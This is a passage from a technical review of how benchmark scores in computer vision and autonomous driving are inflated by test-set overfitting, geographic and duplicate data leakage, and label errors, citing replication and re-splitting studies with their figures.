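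The size of the remaining drop depends on how one corrects for the bias. Simply reweighting the new images by their remeasured frequencies cuts the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but measurements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy. The jackknife, a standard bias correction, brings it to 4.6. The preferred estimate, from a statistical model of the true frequencies, is 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. By that estimate, the matching step caused about 8 of the 11.7 points.

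The remaining 3.6 points could be overfitting, some other difference between the image sets, or more bias of the same kind. Engstrom and colleagues point out that their model doesn't account for some workers being stricter than others. The original images have also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and possibly by different standards, while the new ones passed only the later round.

The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so better models no longer extend their lead on new images. There is still no sign that their lead shrinks, but the interval extends down to 0.92, so about 8% of each gain on the old test set could be false. None of this applies to CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues did not match images on selection frequency, so the drop on that benchmark needs another explanation.

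Recht and colleagues copied the source, the instructions and the worker platform, and checked the labels by hand. Even so, most of the models' apparent failure came from the number of people who looked at each picture, a choice few readers would notice. Robustness benchmarks usually differ from their source datasets much more than this, and their makers rarely measure any equivalent of selection frequency.

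In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching the captions of web images, without anyone choosing pictures by how they looked. ImageNet models did significantly worse on the new dataset. Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to people favouring stereotypical examples of a class when they choose by looking at the image, a bias that a caption search largely avoids.

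### Public and final scores on Kaggle

A rebuilt test set always leaves some doubt about whether it matches the old one. Most Kaggle competitions avoid this problem because their public and final scores come from random parts of one test set. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

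In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average submission's public and final scores were usually within two points of each other, and each was higher about half the time. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its data at random, and three had a public or final test set of only 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but these were brain recordings from only seven people, so the effective sample was very small. Street-scene benchmarks have the same weakness when thousands of frames come from a few drives.

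Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the best public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues looked at the top 10% separately. In the four most popular competitions, which drew up to 35,000 submissions, public and final scores in this group differed by about a point at most. Public scores were too high in one of these competitions and too low in another. Statistical tests did show more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small.

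*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later study of 15 years of Kaggle competitions, also shows large gaps between public and private scores in some of them. We can't tell from a gap alone whether overfitting, a tiny test set or a non-random split caused it.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting, though they say a firm recommendation needs more research. Cityscapes has 500 validation images and 1,525 test images. The comparison is loose because a segmentation image contains many objects, while a classification example has one label, but it gives no reason to assume that Cityscapes is protected against overfitting.

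Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), writing from experience at Kaggle in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, say that these results deeply surprised them and that they now regard leakage as the more serious danger. They also cite the Kaggle study as evidence that public rankings predict final rankings, but this goes somewhat beyond what the study measured. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to analyse changes in rank, because competitors with nearly equal scores can swap many places by chance even when nobody has overfitted.

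### When rankings survive and when they don't

A benchmark with unreliable scores can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. The ImageNet copy preserved the ranking, but it shares its classes, photo site and labelling method with the original. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size of 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. They excluded ImageNet's classes and took images from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned pictures from across the web. They selected the images by using a language model not exposed to ImageNet to compare captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets differ so much that a network could identify which one an image came from with 97% accuracy.

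Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new data. Accuracies were much lower, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, but its advantage was about 28 percentage points on ImageNet and about 20 on the new data. Whether progress was equal therefore depends on whether one measures the gain as a ratio or in percentage points.

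An experimenter who knows the ImageNet ranking might keep adjusting a model until it landed in the expected place. Salaudeen and Hardt guarded against this by giving every model the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, and widening the search only if a model failed to train. The test was still easy in another respect, because several of the nine designs are far apart in accuracy. Each design was also trained separately on ImageNet and ImageNot, so the result doesn't show that the most accurate model trained on ImageNet will also be the best on unfamiliar images.

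*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve networks that had learned image features without labels on several variants of ImageNet, without retraining them for each variant. On Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set, no network moved more than three places, and the rank correlation with the original order works out at 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). Less reassuringly, the correlation drops to 0.60 on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The network called DINO fell from first place on ImageNet to seventh on the renditions and eighth on a set of sketches. MoCo, third on ImageNet and only 0.7 points behind DINO, came first on both of these sets, scoring 24.4% on the renditions against DINO's 18.9%.

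*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of what benchmark results can support, finds that rankings are largely consistent across alternatives to ImageNet and across scoring methods, but that finer comparisons depend on the metric. Mania and colleagues report that Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou's new test set for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, also showed no overfitting. Rankings are therefore more stable than scores when the new data are of the same kind or when the models differ greatly in ability. Robustness papers often meet neither condition, because they compare models a point or two apart on data of a very different kind.

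### Tuning 36,000 models

All of these studies examine existing models. Matteo Fregonara, Tom Viering and Jan van Gemert instead produced the overfitting themselves, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026). Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Choosing them by test score breaks a textbook rule, but the paper lists widely used code that does the equivalent, including the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, the standard deep-learning library. That program keeps the version of the model that scored best on the same images used for the final result.

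The experiment covers CIFAR-10, a small artificial benchmark called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks: RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?). For each benchmark, the researchers took eight models and did 30 runs per model. In each run they drew new training, validation and test sets from a common pool and trained the model once with each of 30 random combinations of settings. This makes 7,200 trained networks per benchmark and 36,000 in all.

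From each group of 30 networks they picked two winners, the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. They then compared the two on the test set. The training data and the available networks are the same for both, so any difference comes from the rule for choosing. The average difference is the inflation:

| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Inflation, in points | Models that move up if only they use test data | Models that move up if all use test data |
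|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.1–0.2 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.2–0.9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MRPC | about 750 | 1.0–1.6 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.7–1.6 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.3–2.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Inflation was largest on the benchmark with the smallest test sets and smallest on the one with the largest, as expected from sampling error, although the tasks also differ in other ways. In 35 of the 40 model-benchmark combinations, inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation (one standard deviation) between runs with different data and settings. It is still harmful because it always raises the score, while ordinary variation can raise or lower it.

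When everyone tunes on the test set, comparisons between models are only slightly distorted. All scores rose by similar amounts, and only 2 of the 40 models overtook another. Both had trailed the model they passed by at most 0.3 points, far less than the variation between runs. The best model was the same on every benchmark.

A ranking becomes unreliable when one developer tunes on the test set and the others tune on validation data. Of the 40 models, 18 moved up when they alone were tuned on the test set. On MRPC, the last-placed model rose from 81.3% to 82.7% and passed two rivals without becoming better at the task. A new method in a robustness paper gets the same advantage if its developers choose settings by their scores on the target dataset and copy the baselines' scores from older papers that did not tune this way.

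Fregonara and colleagues also used the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set to check whether the 0.12-point gain from choosing networks by test score held on new images. It did not. Averaged over the eight models, the networks chosen by test score got 86.1% on the new images, and those chosen by validation score got 86.2%. These results also help interpret the original replication. The networks chosen by validation score had averaged 93.9% on their own test data, so they lost 7.7 points on the rebuilt set, about 60 times the gain from choosing by test score. Tuning of this kind can't account for a drop that large. However, the model designs came out of years of competition on CIFAR-10, and the experiment did not measure any overfitting from that.

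The paper emphasizes that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, since each trial ignores the results of earlier ones. A person or program that learns from each score could inflate results further. The paper also cautions that such comparisons need at least 30 runs per model, and that CIFAR-10 provides little evidence about rankings because the eight models tested on it barely changed places even under the unfair rule. It does not recommend tuning on test data, but it asks researchers who do so to disclose it.

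### No rebuilt test set for segmentation

Nobody appears to have rebuilt the test set of Cityscapes, or of any other segmentation benchmark, by following its original procedure. One likely reason is the amount of work. Labelling another 1,525 images at more than an hour and a half each would take over 2,200 hours, and someone would first have to drive a similar camera car through new cities. The Cityscapes team also picked the images by hand for their diversity, a step at least as delicate as selection frequency. A second team with slightly different tastes might choose busier streets or more distant pedestrians. The original baseline's score varied by almost four points with time of year alone, so a modest drop on a rebuilt set would be hard to interpret.

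The nearest evidence comes from *Self-supervised Augmentation Consistency for Adapting Semantic Segmentation* (2021), which adapts a model to a new dataset without using its labels. Papers on this problem usually report scores on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, whose labels are public. This paper's method had not been tuned on those images, and it scored as well or better on the hidden test set. This suggests that the test cities are not harder than the validation cities, at least for this method, so a method that does clearly worse on the test set may have overfitted the validation images. The paper proposes that others report hidden-test scores too. If many did, researchers could compare methods tuned on the validation set with methods that weren't, without having to collect new images.

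Until someone does this, we have no direct evidence of how much years of competition have inflated Cityscapes scores. The best available guide is the tuning experiment, in which 30 random trials added one to three points on test sets of about 500 examples. The effect could be smaller or larger for segmentation, because each image contains many objects but a few nearby buses can determine a class's score. Unequal tuning could explain a lead of a point or two over a rival, but DeepLabV3+'s fall from 0.77 to 0.26 under severe artificial darkness is far too large to explain this way.

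## Splitting the same data differently: shared places, neighbouring frames and duplicates

Leakage occurs when information about the test examples reaches the model in training, for instance because the same street appears in both the training and test sets. It can inflate even the first test score, whereas benchmark overfitting builds up over many rounds of choosing models by their test scores.

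To measure leakage, researchers keep a dataset's images and labels, split them differently between training and test sets, retrain the models and compare the scores. The cameras, annotators and class definitions stay the same, so they can't explain a change in score, whereas they might if the test set had been rebuilt. But a new split changes both the training data and the test data, and either change can lower scores for reasons unrelated to leakage. The experiments differ mainly in how well they account for this.

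### Why a random split is too easy

A car's camera records many frames a second, so each frame looks almost the same as the next. If researchers split these frames into training and test sets at random, most test frames would have a near-copy in the training set. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) says the model would then be likely to learn which objects go with which background instead of what the objects look like.

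Keeping each recording in one set prevents this, but a second car may record the same street a week later. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats such repeat visits as a separate form of leakage. The kerbs, buildings and lane markings are the same in both recordings, even though the traffic and weather have changed. Only a geographic split, in which no place appears in more than one set, prevents this leakage. Cityscapes, for example, is split by city.

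Both mistakes happen in industry. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) pooled the images from all vehicles, then put a random 70% into training and the rest into validation. Another interviewee's team found drives through the same place in opposite directions. The content was the same but the images looked different, so a search for similar images could easily miss them.

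### Maps drawn from memory

The clearest evidence comes from online mapping, where a model uses a car's current sensor data to draw an overhead view of the surrounding road layout. Some models assign a class to each cell of an overhead grid, which is a form of semantic segmentation. Others trace lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as lines. A traced line counts as correct if its distance from a reference line is below a threshold, with thresholds ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The score is mean average precision (mAP), from 0 to 100.

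Most of this research uses nuScenes, which covers about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2, which covers about 17 km² in six US cities. Their makers had mainly vehicles and pedestrians in mind, so they kept recordings apart but not places. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *StreamMapNet*, found that the training and validation sets share more than 84% of locations in nuScenes and 54% in Argoverse 2. They retrained three mapping methods on geographic splits:

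| Method | nuScenes, original split | nuScenes, geographic split | Argoverse 2, original split | Argoverse 2, geographic split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 40.9 | 18.0 | 30.2 | 25.7 |
| MapTR | 48.7 | 20.9 | 47.5 | 40.2 |
| StreamMapNet | 62.9 | 33.9 | 57.7 | 51.2 |

On nuScenes each method lost about half its score. On Argoverse 2, which has less overlap and more varied roads, the losses were only 11% to 15%. (The Argoverse 2 scores are for a larger area around the car, so only the losses are comparable between the datasets.)

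Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, repeated the exercise with more methods and newly drawn splits. In the original nuScenes split, 79% of validation images and 86% of test images come from within 5 metres of a training image, compared with about 1% in their split. The score of MapTRv2, a successor to MapTR, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Models that classify grid cells also lost accuracy.

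Both teams scored each model on the test data of its own split, so harder streets in the new test sets could explain part of the drop. Lilja and colleagues tried to rule this out by balancing weather, time of day and type of neighbourhood. Two of their other findings are hard to explain without memorization. In one, a model trained on the original split correctly drew a side road and a lane divider that no camera could see. The model used only the current images, so the information could not have come from earlier frames.

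The other comes from adding training data. nuScenes has labels for two frames a second, but the map and the car's position are known for the frames in between, so Lilja and colleagues could train on four times as many frames while keeping the number of training steps about the same. This raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the geographic split. The extra pictures helped the model recognize the same streets but taught it almost nothing about new ones, so a developer using only the original split would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

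Leakage also distorts robustness results by inflating the in-domain score, which makes a model appear to lose more under distribution shift than it does. When Lilja and colleagues held out whole cities of Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 averaged 45.5. That is about 20 points below its score on the original split (65.3), but only about 10 below its score on new streets in familiar cities (55.2). The test sets differ, so these figures are rough, but about half of the apparent drop in new cities may come from the inflated in-domain score.

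### Which conclusions changed

The ranking of the mapping methods stayed mostly the same on the geographic splits, as it did on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, but conclusions about individual design choices were less stable. Mapping models convert camera images into an overhead view, and the original MapTR experiments favoured a conversion technique called GKT. On the geographic nuScenes split, Lilja and colleagues measured 19.0 for GKT, 20.6 for BEVFormer and 21.0 for a third technique, and they consider the differences too small to name a winner.

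Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as well had raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original nuScenes split. Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain on the geographic split of nuScenes, and on the geographic split of Argoverse 2 the score stayed at 48.8.

Earlier researchers had extended mapping models to estimate their uncertainty about each point, which hardly affected accuracy on the original nuScenes split. *MapLightning* (2026) reports that on the geographic split, the same extension lowered the scores of three established methods by 6.8 to 15.2 points. The paper also retrains several older methods, including the one from *DAMap* (2025), which reports its nuScenes results on the standard split. On the geographic split, the DAMap method scores 25.5, slightly below the older MapTRv2 at 26.7.

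Mapping methods are slowly adopting geographic splits. *Polymap* (2025) observes that most still use the original nuScenes split despite its known overlap, but *MapLightning* and *D2HDMap* (2026) use geographic ones.

### The same scenes for both models

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) tests whether memorizing places helps a model that only has to drive well, where the benefit is less obvious than in mapping. It uses NAVSIM, a benchmark for models that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. Each test scene is a moment from a real drive. The model plans the next four seconds, and a simulator scores the plan while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The score, called PDMS, runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort and distance from danger, multiplied by penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. A plan that leaves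 the road scores zero.

In the first version of NAVSIM, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Discarding these would have left too few scenes, so Poh and colleagues instead assigned whole regions of the four cities (Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore) to training, validation or testing, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%.

They then trained four models on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and a laser scanner, while LTF and DrivoR use only cameras. DiffusionDrive and LTF, but not DrivoR, also learn to draw a map of the road. Ego-MLP, the control, receives only the car's own motion and past path, so it cannot recognize a place.

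Poh and colleagues scored each model on the test set of its own split. They also scored both versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. The version trained on the original split had usually seen the same place in another drive, while the version trained on the geographic split had not.

| Test scenes and training split | DiffusionDrive | LTF | DrivoR | Ego-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
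| Own test set, original split | 87.7 | 80.7 | 93.07 | 64.9 |
| Own test set, geographic split | 85.6 | 80.4 | 91.66 | 67.2 |
| Change on own test sets | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Same scenes, original split | 87.45 | 81.02 | 93.16 | 64.34 |
| Same scenes, geographic split | 81.39 | 77.19 | 89.72 | 62.82 |
| Change on the same scenes | −6.1 | −3.8 | −3.4 | −1.5 |

Scores on the models' own test sets understate the effect of leakage. LTF loses only 0.3 points there, but Ego-MLP, which can't have benefited from remembering places, gains 2.3. Poh and colleagues attribute this gain to the different mix of scenes, so an easier test set seems to have offset much of what the other models lost. When the models are tested on identical scenes, which removes the difference in difficulty, LTF's loss grows to 3.8 points.

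The two versions of each model also trained on different scenes, which may explain part of the loss. Ego-MLP has no sensors with which to recognise places, so its loss of 1.5 points gives a rough idea of how much the change of scenes matters on its own. The models with sensors lost two to four times as much.

A better check is to ask where they lost it. Poh and colleagues divided the 7,941 scenes according to whether a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. The table shows how far the original-split version was ahead of the geographic-split version:

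| Model | Lead at visited places (6,769 scenes) | Lead at unvisited places (1,172 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Models trained on the original split have no clear lead at places they had not seen in training, so generally better driving does not explain their lead elsewhere. DiffusionDrive's lead at these unseen places is 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Having seen the street in training helped the original-split version nearly as much as having trained on the test scene itself, with a lead of roughly 7 points in both cases.

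Nearly two thirds of the unvisited scenes are in Singapore, so comparing visited with unvisited places is partly comparing cities. Within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh separately, all three models with sensors still have a larger lead at visited places, though DrivoR's difference in Boston could be chance. LTF's negative figure comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. Poh and colleagues suspect that the larger share of Singapore scenes in the geographic training set helped there, but their direct test was inconclusive.

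### Roads that no camera could see

The maps that DiffusionDrive and LTF produce give more direct evidence. About 65% of the mapped area is hidden from the car, either outside the camera images or behind something. DiffusionDrive trained on the original split reached an IoU for road of 0.65 in the hidden area and 0.66 in the visible area, and its IoU for lane centre lines was slightly higher in the hidden area. The version trained on the geographic split scored 0.48 for hidden road and 0.54 for visible road. Its IoU for hidden lane centre lines was 0.10, compared with 0.35 for the original-split version. Both models use only the current frame, so the information about hidden areas must come from training.

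Both models still showed a gap between the two splits when Poh and colleagues retrained them without the mapping task, which rewards a model for knowing the layout and so could have caused the memorization. DiffusionDrive's gap stayed about the same (5.6 points with the task, 5.5 without), and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had a mapping task, also shows a gap. The retraining runs used one random seed per model, so it is less certain that LTF's gap grew than that both gaps persisted.

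Most of the lost points come from plans that score zero. For DiffusionDrive, the share of scenes scoring zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while the average on the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. Some of these zeros result from small errors. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, the geographic-split models planned a path a few decimetres too far to the left and scored zero, while the original-split models scored 98. The size of the inflation therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on memorisation, and a more lenient rule might show a smaller gap.

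The four models rank in the same order on both splits, but the gaps between them change. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrinks from 6.4 points to 4.2, and DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grows from 5.7 to 8.3. Because there are only four models and the gaps are large, the unchanged order is weak evidence that a geographic split would preserve the ranking of models one point apart. DiffusionDrive lost 2.6 points more than DrivoR, which would be enough to reverse many published comparisons.

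Poh and colleagues also retrained SparseDrive, a planner that maps the road and detects other road users, on the geographic nuScenes split. Its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3, its object-detection score fell from 41.8 to 32.8, and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. The lower detection score casts some doubt on a common assumption, found in Yuan and colleagues, *Polymap* and *MapLightning*, that shared places are a minor problem for object detection because different cars are on the road each time. But each version of SparseDrive was scored on its own split, so harder test streets may explain some of the drop. Nobody seems to have tested detectors from both splits on the same scenes, so the assumption still needs more support.

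### A city removed without any loss

A few months earlier, *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) had reached the opposite conclusion about memorized places. Its main experiment replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives within 20 metres of the car. The model scored 91.1 on NAVSIM with the stored features, 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. A planner can therefore do very well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic if it knows the road and its own speed.

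Löwens and colleagues tested separately whether ordinary models store places in their weights, which the previous result does not show. They removed all Pittsburgh scenes from the training data and tested DrivoR on Pittsburgh scenes in the second version of NAVSIM. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, though it should have fallen if the model had relied on remembered streets. Removing two towns from the training data of Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, also did not hurt performance. They concluded that memorization was unlikely to be the main explanation for high scores.

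Poh and colleagues replied by repeating the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes from the first version of NAVSIM. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. Poh and colleagues point to a stage added in the second version of NAVSIM, which uses artificial images rendered from viewpoints off the car's actual path. Remembering a street may be less useful there. On only the recorded scenes from that version, DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points and LTF lost 15.9.

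This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments also used different models. Löwens and colleagues tested only DrivoR, which lost the least of the three models with sensors in the same-scenes comparison, and Poh and colleagues did not repeat the Pittsburgh experiment with it. Chance may also have contributed. The Pittsburgh part of the test has 174 recorded scenes from only 19 drives, and the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's loss on them runs from 12.0 to 28.9 points. With so few drives, a rise of 3.7 points could easily be noise, though noise alone is unlikely to hide a loss of 15 points or more. Scoring DrivoR with and without Pittsburgh, separately on the recorded and the rendered scenes, would do much to settle the question.

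Removing a whole city is also a less precise test than a geographic split, because it removes both the streets the model memorised and everything else it could have learned about how that city builds its roads. For benchmarks that score recorded scenes, comparing visited and unvisited places gives the stronger evidence, and it supports Poh and colleagues. It is still unclear whether rendered scenes remove the advantage.

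### Exact duplicates

Overlap can also take the cruder form of duplicate images. The AICrowd Mapping Challenge is a popular dataset for outlining buildings in satellite images, with 280,741 training images and 60,317 validation images. In *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023) searched it for copies using a perceptual hash, a short code that depends on an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. They shrank each image, computed the strength of its spatial frequencies, kept the values for the 64 lowest frequencies and recorded whether each value was above or below their average. They counted two images as duplicates if all 64 bits matched. They also hashed rotated and mirrored versions of the images to catch copies altered in those ways.

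They found that 93.45% of the validation images also occur in the training set, or about 97% counting rotated and mirrored copies. The training set also contains many duplicates. Removing these and every image that also appeared in the validation set left 15,392 of the 280,741 training images.

To estimate the effect, Adimoolam and colleagues scored HiSup, a published model trained on this dataset, separately on test images with and without a copy in the training set. Its average precision was 79.7 on images with a copy and 65.4 on those without one. It scored 79.4 on the whole test set because so few images had no copy.

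This design keeps the model fixed and changes the images, so the unseen images might be harder. Scoring a model trained on the cleaned dataset on the same two groups would show how much harder, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. It does report another sign of memorization, which is that HiSup and another model reproduce errors in the reference labels, such as when an annotator missed part of a building. A validation set with the same wrong labels scores these errors as correct.

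The other two building datasets in the study, INRIA and SpaceNet 2, have no serious duplication. Their few matches were blank images or featureless patches of water and grass. Since AICrowd's images come from SpaceNet, its duplicates probably arose when someone cut up and repackaged the originals. An automatic check would have caught them in a few milliseconds per image.

### Neighbouring tiles in drone images

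Researchers usually cut large aerial images into small tiles before training. This creates a problem similar to duplication, because tiles from one photograph share the light, the season and often the same object, even though they aren't copies. Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, using a model that labels every pixel of a drone image with a tree species. They cut images of 47 forest sites in the Black Forest, each 100 metres square, into tiles about 2.5 metres wide, so a single tree crown can cover several tiles.

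They trained a network on 80% of the tiles from some of the sites, then tested it on the remaining 20%, as in an ordinary random split. They also tested it on seven sites it had never seen, an approach known as spatially blocked validation. They repeated this five times with different sites. The random split overestimated performance on new sites by 14.6% with 40 training sites, 17.7% with 25 and 27.9% with 10.

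Adding training sites reduced the problem but did not remove it, and flipping and recolouring the training images, a common technique, made no significant difference. Kattenborn and colleagues also measured how similar tiles are at different distances. Similarity fell steeply over the first 20 metres and then levelled off, but distant tiles from the same site were still more alike than tiles from different sites. Leaving a gap of a few metres between training and test tiles would therefore not be enough. In an earlier review, Kattenborn had found that more than 90% of comparable studies used random splits.

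Kattenborn and colleagues consider a random split appropriate when the aim is to complete a map of one area and the labelled samples are spread randomly over it. It is a mistake to present the result as performance on new areas. Similarly, a company whose cars only use streets it has already filmed might reasonably care about the score on those streets. But a claim of robustness is about other places, so it needs a split that withholds them from training.

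### Splits built to contain a chosen shift

A geographic split removes an unwanted similarity between training and test data. Researchers can also split data to create a difference they want to study. *ControlledShifts*, the benchmark for predicting where road users will move next, does this with about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo. One function describes each scene by some property, and a second uses that description to choose which scenes to withhold for testing.

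The benchmark has three such splits. One withholds the 15% of scenes with the most bystanders, meaning road users who do not affect what the car should do. Another withholds the 15% with the highest score for potential danger, and the third withholds groups of scenes whose road layouts differ most clearly from the rest. A uniform random split is the control.

On the random split, the average error in the predicted final position was only 0.6% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes. It was 21% higher with many bystanders, 11% higher in dangerous scenes and 13% higher on unusual road layouts. All the scenes come from one dataset, so a change of camera or annotator can't explain the increases.

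Even so, the numbers do not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because a dangerous scene may be hard to predict even for a model that has trained on thousands of them. Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty would require testing a model trained on the random split on the same withheld scenes, as Poh and colleagues did with places. *ControlledShifts* compares each model with a version trained on the random split, but tests that version on different scenes. In the bystander test, the researchers also deleted the bystanders from the withheld scenes, so the models faced both an unusual selection of scenes and an artificial change to them.

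The rankings also depend heavily on how robustness is measured. Wayformer ranked first of the five models by error relative to a simple baseline, but fourth by how well it kept its performance under shift. The baseline, which ignores the road and all other traffic, ranked first on the second measure.

### What geographic splits cost

Because streets differ between regions, assigning whole regions to one set changes what the sets contain. In the geographic split of NAVSIM, Las Vegas makes up 55.6% of the test scenes, up from 33.5%. Singapore, the only one of the four cities where people drive on the left, rises from 6.1% to 9.4% of the training data. Scores from the two splits are therefore not comparable, and researchers have to retrain every baseline.

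Geographic splits can also waste data. According to Lilja and colleagues, an early geographic split of nuScenes discarded some of the original test images and used large, uniform neighbourhoods, which left each set with little variety. Yuan and colleagues' split of Argoverse 2 has no separate test set, so developers have to choose and evaluate their models on the same images. Lilja and colleagues avoided both problems by drawing many small regions by hand, while keeping the usual proportions of 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test data. Small regions have more borders, though, and a few test images near those borders still show training streets. A geographic test set for the second version of NAVSIM would also need new artificial images, which take one to two hours of computing per scene.

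The main drawback of splitting by area is that a test set with thousands of images may cover only a few separate areas, so the score depends heavily on which areas those are. When Lilja and colleagues held out different cities of Argoverse 2 in turn, MapTRv2 scored 48.8 on Pittsburgh, 47.2 on Miami and 40.5 on the other four cities together. This 8-point range is larger than the gap between most competing methods. They recommend training on each combination and reporting the average, which takes three times the computing for three combinations.

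## Correcting or redefining the labels

Researchers can change the labels of test images without retraining any models, whereas splitting a dataset differently means retraining all of them. They can keep a model's predictions and score them again with corrected labels or another class list, so any change in the score must come from the labels.

### How accurate pixel labels are

Cityscapes annotators label distant objects first. They outline a building loosely, letting the polygon run behind a parked car, and then draw the car on top, so they trace the shared boundary only once. They mark regions they can't identify as void, and a quality check follows.

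Two annotators agreed on 98% of pixels outside void regions, but road and buildings dominate this figure because it counts pixels rather than objects. The remaining 2% is about 40,000 pixels per image, the same area as 40 distant pedestrians of 1,000 pixels each.

Even small differences along outlines affect the score. Cordts and colleagues shrank the reference labels to half size, enlarged them again and scored the result against the originals. This changed only fine detail, but it lowered mIoU to 97.2% and a version of mIoU weighted toward small objects to 92.6%.

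A labeling error of a given size lowers the IoU of a small class more than that of a large one. Suppose a bicycle covers 1,000 pixels and the annotator leaves out 200 of them. A model that finds the whole bicycle gets 800 true positives and 200 false positives, so its IoU is 800/1,000, or 0.80. If the annotator leaves 200 pixels out of a road that covers 1,000,000, a perfect prediction scores 999,800/1,000,000, or 0.9998. Since mIoU weights both classes equally, the bicycle error lowers it about a thousand times as much. Missing the bicycle entirely lowers the score further, because all 1,000 pixels then count as false positives.

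### Finding errors with a trained network

Rechecking every image by eye is slow, so researchers use a segmentation network to choose which regions people should check. In *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets*, Rottmann and Reese (2022) start with a network's predictions on images it has not trained on. They group neighbouring pixels of the same predicted class into regions and pick out the regions where no pixel is labelled as that class. Either the network or the annotator must be wrong. A second model estimates the probability that the network is right, using the region's size and shape and the network's uncertainty about its pixels. People then check the regions where this probability is highest.

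To test the method, Rottmann and Reese deleted objects of 500 to 10,000 pixels from the Cityscapes validation labels and counted how many it recovered. Depending on the network and the number of deletions, it found 36% to 65% of them when the training labels were intact. On scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, it found 54% to 85%. Ranking the disagreements greatly reduced the number to review. In one Cityscapes test, a reviewer would have had to check 2,244 regions to find all 127 planted errors, while the ranked list had 266 regions and included 96 of the errors.

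They then searched for real errors, reviewing 200 candidates per dataset and confirming only clear cases:

| Dataset | Images searched | Confirmed errors among 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,975 | 115 |
| Cityscapes, validation | 500 | 106 |
| PASCAL VOC, validation | 2,857 | 95 |
| COCO-Stuff, validation | 5,000 | 134 |
| ADE20K, validation | 2,000 | 104 or 110 (the paper gives both) |

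COCO-Stuff and ADE20K are collections of everyday scenes. The counts don't show which dataset has the highest error rate, and they are minimums because the reviewers stopped at 200 candidates. The method only detects regions that the annotators missed or assigned to the wrong class, so it can't find labels for objects that don't exist.

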